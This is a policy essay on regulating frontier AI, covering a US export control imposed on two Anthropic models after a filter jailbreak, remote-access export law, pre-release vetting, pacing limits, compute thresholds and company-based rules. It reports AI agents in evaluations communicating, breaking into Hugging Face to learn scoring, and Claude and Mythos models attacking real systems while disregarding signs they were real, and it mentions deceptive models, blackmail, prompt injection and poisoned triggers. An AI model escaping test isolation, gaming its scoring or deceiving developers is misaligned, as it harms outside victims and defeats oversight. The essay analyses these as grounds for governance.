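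Those tests are Anthropic's own, but they are specific enough for a rival or an official to repeat, and they make it hard to believe that the exploit itself was the danger. The government had a stronger argument about how far the filter could be trusted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If one group can get past the filter for a harmless result, another may get past it for a harmful one. Anthropic replies that its filters also block many probably innocent requests that resemble dangerous ones, and that Amazon's technique got only requests of that kind through. Outsiders could not judge between these positions in June, because the administration published no evidence.

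Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order, which SC Media says drew more than 100 signatories. They wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The complaint has force because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Signatories who used the model at work also had an interest in getting it back.

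A rule that names its target can make people suspect that the government chose the target for unstated reasons. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with comparable abilities. These facts don't prove a political motive, but it would have been much harder to suspect one if the rule had covered every model above a stated level of ability.

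### An export of the model, of its answers, or of nothing?

Suppose a programmer in Canada sends Fable 5 a question and a server in Virginia sends back a reply. Export law applies only if something controlled crossed the border, and three things could qualify.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law because they are a technical item that a developer can hand over. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both think access to them would probably count as a release of technology. But the programmer never receives the weights. A control on them would cover Anthropic's foreign staff who work with the files directly and anyone the company sent a copy to, but not its ordinary customers.

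The second candidate is the model's answer. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a reply that explained how to build controlled hacking software might qualify, but a reply about French verbs would not. This theory supports restrictions on particular outputs, and Rozenshtein thinks it could support a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The strength of the legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review raises two further problems. First, the letter controlled the models by name and did not specify any outputs or the controlled items they might relate to. Second, an answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

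BIS took the view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have built cloud businesses on this interpretation. Under it, the Canadian programmer has bought a service, and no controlled item has left Virginia.

The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to a spreadsheet, because a rival can use the answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The analogy is fair but somewhat generous to Anthropic, because recovering source code is slow and difficult, whereas distillation can be cheap. Even so, the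 department would need a new regulation, or at least a new interpretation, to treat each question and answer as a release of the teacher model.

Congress has behaved as though BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, and the bill was still pending when the letter went out. BIS's own November rule on chips also suggests that the agency lacks this power. The rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to such companies. The licence still attaches to a physical chip, and the remote customer is part of how the chip will be used, so BIS did not have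 to claim that renting a chip over the internet is an export. Serving a model from Virginia involves no shipment of a chip abroad that BIS could license.

For ordinary customers, then, the best answer is "nothing" under the regulations as BIS had explained them before June. Other legal routes also have difficulties. Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind it bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as these. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with stated technical characteristics into a temporary list category, 0Y521. Every developer would then know what the government considered dangerous, but the category would not settle whether remote use is an export.

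No court decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, and a long lawsuit against the government while its best products were switched off would have looked bad to investors.

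### Eighteen days

The government first eased its controls on 26 June, for Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in an annex, or to their foreign employees. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5, which had stronger filters, remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the concern was who would use the models, because officials could check a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5's customers could be anyone.

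Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. But it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

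Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In the statement Miller quotes, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Customers had access again the next day. The fix Anthropic describes changed the filter, a separate system around the model, rather than the weights. The June letter had treated the two models as hazardous items, but officials lifted the controls based on evidence of how one product behaved with its safeguards running.

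They also obtained promises about conduct. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for official testing. Lifting the order placed no comparable obligations on the developers of the other models that had reproduced the exploit.

The shutdown's wider effects are harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from commentators. A Lawfare essay argues that it damaged foreign users' trust in American AI in ways that will be hard to repair. It points to Sakana, a Japanese AI company, which advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models they could run themselves. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, says the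 order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. These are plausible reactions to an 18-day outage that came without warning, but neither account measures how many customers left permanently or whether the shutdown prevented any attacks.

If customers did move to models whose weights they hold themselves, the order made future orders of its kind less effective, because a foreign bank that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre can ignore a letter to the developer.

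### Reviewing releases in advance

The administration has since concentrated on models that developers have not yet released. On the day it allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, although no licence requirement applied. *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said officials were approving access customer by customer. Altman agreed to this but said it was not the long-term arrangement OpenAI preferred.

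The closest thing it had to a legal basis was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would authorise it.

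Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt lower-cost open models. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unknown which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered because in September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Reed (2026) reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the White House cyber office withheld all 30 of the framework's records when someone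 sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Only a small group has seen the framework, and a developer outside that group can't tell whether its next model is covered. There may be good reasons to keep some of it secret, since a detailed account of how officials test for hacking ability could help people defeat the tests, but that doesn't explain withholding the framework's scope.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Kessler's testimony supports that reading. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The MONITOR Act would replace the voluntary framework with a statutory duty to obtain approval. Until Congress passes such a law,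 the sanction for a developer that declines a voluntary review is another letter like the one of 12 June, and the legality of such letters is still uncertain.

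## How well does regulating training and deployment work?

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter applied to two models that Anthropic had already released. A rule on training or deployment can take effect before a model exists, and it can require different precautions at each stage of development. But these activities are hard to define, because developers keep finding new ways to make models more capable.

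*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the general argument for regulating conduct. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In this view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A list of dangerous models would not include any of this information.

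The right precautions also change as the work proceeds. Before a large training run, a developer can secure its data centre and decide which results would make it stop. During the run, it can test saved copies of the partly trained model. Before staff start using the finished model, it can limit which networks the model reaches. Filters for public users matter only at release. A rule that applies only once there is a product comes too late to require any of these precautions except the filters. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive developers, will probably emerge during training, when it is hardest to detect.

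Officials who know how much compute and data a developer plans to use in pre-training can also estimate how large an advance to expect. The estimate relies on "scaling laws", which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes as measured regularities linking those inputs to how well the resulting model predicts text. It is rough, because models sometimes have abilities that nobody forecast. But it could give officials months to prepare, whereas the Commerce Department acted on Fable 5 three days after its release.

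### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

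Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 also attacked a real software project during a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

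The harm at Hugging Face came before any release, so a law that requires approval for release, like the MONITOR Act, would have applied too late. An export control would not have applied, because nobody sent the weights anywhere or gave a foreigner access to them. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

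These attacks happened during tests, so a law that only required more testing before internal deployment might produce more such incidents. The law would also have to regulate how testers isolate the agents, who watches them, who can stop them, and how quickly the developer must warn an outside victim. These duties need to bind whoever runs the test, because a rule that applied only to developers would not have covered the government institute in the British case.

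The number of agents matters too. An evaluator who examined one copy of OpenAI's model might have learned little about what 1,200 copies would do together. How many copies to run and whether they can communicate are decisions about conduct, and those decisions can change in an afternoon while the weights stay the same.

Internal deployment is harder to define than release, which has a date and usually an announcement. A researcher might ask a new model to repair some of the company's training software, both to test the model and to get the software fixed. If stricter duties began only when the company declared testing over, it would have a reason to keep testing indefinitely. The model's access would be a firmer trigger. The duties could begin when the company first lets a model connect to the internet or change the company's working systems, even if the company still calls this testing.

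Rules on internal use can also cover combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no access to dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has learned some of that data. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they might pose a serious risk. They also describe a company that uses a powerful model privately to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other systems and staff. The EU's possible exemption for models used only in-house would leave cases like these to the developer's judgement.

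### Limits on the pace of development

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act contains the purest activity-based rule in any current US proposal. Under the discussion draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the bill.

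These limits would govern how fast a developer works and how much of that work it automates. Regulators could apply them without finding that a particular model is dangerous, even to a company that never releases anything. The concern is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation faster than the last, until people can no longer check the results.

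A limit on inputs would be easier to administer. For example, officials might bar a developer from more than doubling its training compute each year, and check this against its chips and electricity use. But if better methods tripled what each operation achieves in the same year, the developer could obey the limit and still make as much progress as a sixfold increase in compute would have brought with the old methods.

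A limit on capabilities would close that gap if people could agree how to measure them. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A developer could then improve its model's ability to act while barely changing its perplexity. Both companies would be subject to the limit, so each has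 an interest in the choice of measure, but Kaplan's objection would apply to almost any single score.

It is also unclear what counts as "meaningful human oversight." In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve the training software, or one who lets the agent run the experiments and pick the best results. Lorica is generally wary of new AI rules, but the questions are fair. If a person approves thousands of an agent's changes a day without reading them, the paperwork will show human oversight that did not really happen.

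Amodei proposes a simpler rule that would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An inspector can check a waiting period by counting days. But regulators would still have to decide which work improves the next model, and Lorica's engineer would be a borderline case here as well. Fourteen days would also delay a developer little if it needed most of that time for testing anyway, so the length of the wait matters more than the principle of requiring one.

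More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction produce AI above a given capability level. In response to the usual objection that limits at home would let China win, they argue that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies that copy from American ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and fewer secrets to steal. However, this would slow a rival only to the extent that it depends on copying.

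Whoever sets the limits would also have great power over companies. In November, officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (apparently CAISI under a new name) were reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An agency that can tell a company how fast to improve its products needs more protection from political pressure than one that only collects reports. After the dispute over Fable 5, a developer on bad terms with the government would have reason to question how officials chose its limit.

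### What counts as training?

Most of the laws now in force are less ambitious. They depend on whether a developer's training compute has passed a threshold, and that compute is harder to calculate than it seems.

Even choosing when the rules should start to apply is difficult. On the first day of a very large training run, the developer has used almost none of the compute that will eventually bring it under the law, so a rule that applies from that day has to rely on how much the developer plans to use. The European Commission chose the start of the main pre-training run. This is sensible because the large spending on chips begins then, but it leaves out the earlier work of gathering data and testing methods on small models.

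The next problem is which operations to include. An invented example shows how much depends on the answer:

| Work done by the developer | Operations | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 6 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| Part of the run lost in a crash and repeated | 1 × 10^25 | Excluded | Included |
| Generating synthetic data with an older model | 2 × 10^25 | Excluded | Included |
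| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | 1.5 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| An experimental technique that added nothing | 0.5 × 10^25 | Excluded | Included |
| **Total** | | **7.5 × 10^25** | **1.1 × 10^26** |

The developer falls outside the American laws if it counts only the operations that directly shaped the final weights, but is covered if it counts everything it did to produce the model. It could honestly use either method. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that two states with the same threshold could interpret it differently, so the same model would be covered in one and exempt in the other. Regulators would have to audit the training practices of developers near the threshold to find out which method they had used.

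When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training used about 99 per cent of training compute, so reinforcement learning was too small to matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers were putting the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected the share to rise. A law that counted only pre-training would miss this growing share, so California's SB 53 also counts the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that a developer carries out after the original run.

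Training and deployment would be harder to separate for models that keep learning after deployment. If a service updates its weights from its conversations with users, running the model is partly also training it. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 10^12 operations for a model with 500 billion parameters, so a service that handled a trillion tokens a day would use 10^24 operations daily. A law that counted all of these as training would put the model past 10^26 operations in 100 days through use alone, while a law that counted none would let a developer move some of its training into the deployed service. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might distinguish the two activities by how heavily each updates the weights, but they doubt that the boundary would be clear in practice.

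They also raise the case of a model that discovers a better design for its successor. The old model is above the compute threshold, but the new one needs so little compute that it falls below. A legislature could cover the new model because a covered model helped create it, but it would then have to decide whether the same applies to the next generation, and what to do when human researchers contributed half the idea.

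Disputes over how to count compute hardly matter for the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models will probably exceed any threshold a legislature sets now, whatever the counting method. A company far above the threshold can simply report the broad figure. The counting method determines whether smaller, efficient models exceed it, and compute is a poor guide to how dangerous those models are.

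### More capability from the same weights

OpenAI's o1 models are the classic example of how a compute threshold can miss capable models. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which "thinks" at length before it answers. It also released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 at coding and mathematics within months. OpenAI had found a new way to achieve high performance that the threshold didn't measure.

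*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways to raise a model's capability after training. A developer or customer can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Software built around the model can give it memory, tools and a loop in which it plans, acts and checks the result. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses heavy computing at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put the second model at a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one.

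Ansari reviewed the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to run-time computing. Even the EU's broad count of computing leaves out the hours a finished model runs on a customer's problem. To include reasoning at run time, a court would have to read the phrase "used for its training" very loosely. Caputo adds that the EU wrote its systemic-risk rules for "models", though much of the risk may come from the systems people build from them.

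Caputo thought in early 2025 that pre-training might be close to its limits. But Anthropic evidently still thinks pre-training is important enough that delaying a run counts as a safety measure, so thresholds based on training still serve a purpose. Ansari regards these thresholds as a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens afterwards.

Ansari then examines 20 mechanisms that could regulate how models are run. They monitor what models do, verify which model a provider is running, or enforce limits on a model's use. For 15 of the 20, the underlying technology is already in commercial use. Ansari made these ratings alone, but a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. More importantly, the ratings assume a cooperative provider and users of low or medium skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs a model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls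 built into the weights, although controls on the platform that serves the model can survive.

Cloud companies are the natural place to apply such rules because they own the machines. They could identify the customers who buy the most computing and keep records of what those customers run. This is manageable for training, where a few large clients rent thousands of chips for months. It is harder for deployment, where customers send enormous numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and checking each request intrudes on privacy far more than checking a training run. The rules would not cover people who run small models on their own hardware.

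A run-time rule could still be narrow. It might require anyone who runs more than a set number of agents together, with access to outside networks, to isolate them properly and have a person monitor them. Such a rule could have covered the July evaluation at OpenAI without any calculation of training compute. But as ordinary companies begin to use agents in large numbers, an activity-based rule aimed at a handful of laboratories would also cover a large part of the economy, including insurers and retailers.

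### Regulating only uses

Some critics would avoid these problems by regulating only what people do with AI, not training or model design. Lorica's default is to apply existing laws to AI applications within particular industries. A banking regulator can already recognise an unfair lending decision without knowing how many operations went into the software that made it. Rules on use would still apply when developers found a new training method, and developers could experiment without licences or technical standards. Legislators would also act on harms they can identify instead of guessing which research will prove dangerous.

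The idea has already influenced legislation such as the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on building AI but not on using it. Critics said building AI was the part that mattered most for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Events at Hugging Face support those critics, since the harm happened before there was any use outside OpenAI to regulate. A defender of use rules could answer that OpenAI was itself using the agents, and that general law already applies to a company whose software damages someone else's. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*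 (2026). A court can order compensation for a hacked website, but that remedy is much less useful if the next escape does more damage than any company could pay for. And if "use" includes a developer's own experiments, a use rule in effect regulates development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users often can't do much to prevent the harm. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive, a hospital or law firm that buys access will probably never detect it. The customer may even be the victim, and a rule on how people use AI makes little sense as protection against a system that blackmails or defrauds them. A use rule would also do little to restrain a terrorist, who already intends to break a more serious law.

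Their other objection is cost, and their main example is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. Because the bill defined a decision broadly, it could have covered small preliminary choices, such as using a chatbot to draft a job description. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states. By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI development.

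The paper overstates who the Texas bill would have burdened. Its example is a small business that advertises a job on social media, but the paper also says the bill exempted companies that count as small under federal rules. A medium-sized employer would be a better example. The bill was also unusually broad, and a law limited to final decisions on loans or insurance claims would burden far fewer people. The general point still holds for frontier risks, because legislators cannot list in advance every dangerous use of a general-purpose model. A use rule meant to prevent catastrophe would therefore have to be either very broad or full of gaps.

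The two kinds of rule can operate together, and Caputo notes that governments often add frontier rules on top of existing ones in fields such as housing and consumer protection. A bank can check whether its lending decisions discriminate against some customers, but it has no practical way to check how the developer trained the model it uses, or what the model did in the laboratory before the bank bought access.

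## Should the rules attach to the company instead?

A law could apply to companies without first defining a model or counting training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed such a law in July 2025, in a paper that Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office. The law would cover companies based on their spending on advanced AI research, and would then regulate their conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit the proposal to frontier risks and call it exploratory.

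### A billion dollars a year

Their sample wording defines covered research as any activity meant to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data. The work must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A newcomer planning to spend that much would therefore have duties before it had trained anything.

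The purpose test excludes a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software, because the software is meant only to drive. The test would be harder to apply to a robotics company that trains models on text and video but denies having any wider aim. Officials would have to prove that aim from research plans and internal messages.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration. A legislature could change the sum, count only spending on computing, or also require a model above a compute threshold. They expect a spending test to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and a legislator with no technical training can keep track of the companies. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups and let a government with few AI experts concentrate them on a handful of firms.

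Rules that attach to the company would follow the example of financial regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that under US law, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI service could pose a systemic risk similar to that of a large bank. Attackers might hide instructions in web pages that the service's agents read, or plant text in its training data that makes the model malfunction when it receives a signal. Either attack could disrupt businesses across the economy, even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon.

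The comparison with banks is a better argument for regulating companies than for measuring their research budgets. A bank's assets give a fair idea of the damage its failure would do. Research spending indicates a different risk, which is how likely a company is to build something new and powerful. One company could spend $1 billion and have no customers, while another could serve 100 million people with a model it had licensed. The number of users would be a closer equivalent to a bank's assets for estimating the damage if a popular service failed. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses that measure for online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users.

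Some proposals also borrow an institution from finance. The Cato Institute points to FINRA, the industry body that regulates US securities firms, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. A Lawfare essay describes a similar body for AI, an idea now under consideration inside the executive branch. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and a developer could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The essay acknowledges the fear that industry would capture such a body and relies on careful governance design to prevent that.

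### Risks that belong to no single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some serious risks have nothing to do with a model's properties, so testing models would not reveal them. A developer might guard a powerful training algorithm badly, allowing a foreign state to steal it. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its models under control. It might also quietly abolish the internal body that was meant to notice such problems. A legislature could try to list the dangerous algorithms, but describing them in a statute might give the secrets away.

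A single model with undetected dangerous tendencies can also compromise many systems inside a company if staff use it to train its successors or watch for intruders. The break-in at Hugging Face likewise depended on how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents.

Company-wide duties would also make it less important to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and add software to them, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a developer report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or running, and sooner if it made a decision likely to bring a large jump in capability. Officials and developers could still disagree about what is "major", but a developer could not avoid reporting by calling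 a new system an update.

### Two separate claims

The proposal combines a claim about coverage, that a company's size should decide whether the law applies to it, with a claim about duties, that they should extend to the company's conduct as a whole. A legislature can accept either without the other:

| | Duties concern particular models | Duties concern the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute triggers the law** | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must test that model before release | Anyone who has trained such a model must vet staff and protect research secrets |
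| **Company spending triggers the law** | Anyone who spends $1 billion a year must test each model before release | Anyone who spends $1 billion a year must vet staff and protect research secrets |

The example of the stolen algorithm supports company-wide duties but not an exemption for small companies, since a start-up founded by twenty researchers from a leading laboratory might know secrets just as valuable. A legislator might also agree that spending is easy to track and still not want officials to supervise a company's hiring or boardroom. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves call a compute trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step.

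They also leave open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would only require developers to disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would subject developers to constant inspection like that of nuclear power plants.

### Four cases

A spending trigger works best while the danger stays with the company that paid to create it. A developer that spends $3 billion a year might train forty models with 5 × 10^25 operations each. That adds up to 2 × 10^27 operations, but no single model reaches the American threshold of 10^26. The developer might run hundreds of these models together as agents, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model. A spending trigger would cover the developer from the beginning, while a training rule would do so only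 if it added up the compute for all forty models. The European threshold is low enough to cover each model the company sells, but it would treat each one separately.

The result is different for a firm of thirty people that spends $4 million distilling a strong model. Its spending is 1/250 of the billion-dollar trigger, and it probably uses too little training compute to meet a compute trigger. A capability trigger would apply if somebody tested the model, and a rule on distillation would apply if officials found out about the distillation. Regulating large companies helps only indirectly. The developer of the original model might have to watch for customers who collect the model's answers in bulk, but that doesn't help if the model's weights are already public.

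DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Bommasani and colleagues cite as a small developer with an influential model, is a less clear-cut example. Its R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS notes that the computing behind the whole project seems to have cost much more. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous 12 months. Counting a year's spending can bring in a cheap model from an expensive programme, though the firm of thirty would still be exempt.

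The sample definition makes no exception for foreign companies, so it would cover a foreign laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and posts its weights online. But if the laboratory had no office, staff or assets in the United States, an American court would struggle to make it open its accounts or appoint a risk officer. A rule attached to the model works better here, because officials can download the model, test it, and regulate the domestic companies that use it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models that commercial buyers would have to check, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. Foreign developers would have to register to reach those buyers, and the government could suspend a registration to stop sales. The paper leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model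 for its own use should also have to check. A company rule would have more force if the laboratory also sold a service to Americans, because it would then have customers to lose.

Finally, suppose a criminal gang steals the weights of a covered developer's model. The gang has spent nothing on AI research and trained nothing, so neither a spending trigger nor a training trigger applies to it. Only a rule on possessing or running the model would cover it. Company-wide duties are more useful before the theft, when better vetting and security might prevent it. They matter even more for a secret algorithm, because an employee can memorize it and leave officials no file to seize.

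### Spin-offs and small developers

A developer might try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its research among four subsidiaries, each of which spends $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts can already "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible, and that banking regulators already treat firms under common control as a group. Evasion would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 already counts the revenue of affiliates, which it defines as firms under common control "directly or indirectly", according to the text in AGORA. The July FRONTIER Act also counted affiliates, according to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk.

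These methods work when a company has been split artificially, but not when the companies are actually independent. If a developer's best researchers leave and raise their own money, nobody controls both companies. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter critique written before the California law passed, points out a general weakness of size thresholds, which is that a large company can buy the work from an exempt one.

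Spending can be as hard to measure as compute. A company that trains models in its own data centres has to put a price on the chips it uses, and a low price might keep the company under the threshold. But a research budget includes failed runs and abandoned experiments. A narrow count of compute leaves these out, a loophole that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns about. Auditors are also used to examining company accounts.

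Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that small but dangerous developers are a harder problem. They say that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, entity-based rules would still be necessary for the leading companies but might not be adequate. A second set of company rules could cover the smaller developers while there were only a few, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small. They consider restrictions on using and possessing powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in infrastructure that can withstand attacks. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks. Their proposal is therefore a much better way to discover new dangers at the frontier than to contain them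 once they have spread.

Other researchers would keep the trigger on the model. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued three months before the Carnegie paper that the special problems of these models come from the models rather than their makers. They prefer compute thresholds combined with other tests, and would protect small firms through exemptions or lighter duties. Bommasani and colleagues also found general company thresholds undesirable. OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount, while a measure of overall size could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. That objection is strong against tests based on headcount or revenue, but much weaker against one based on spending on advanced AI.

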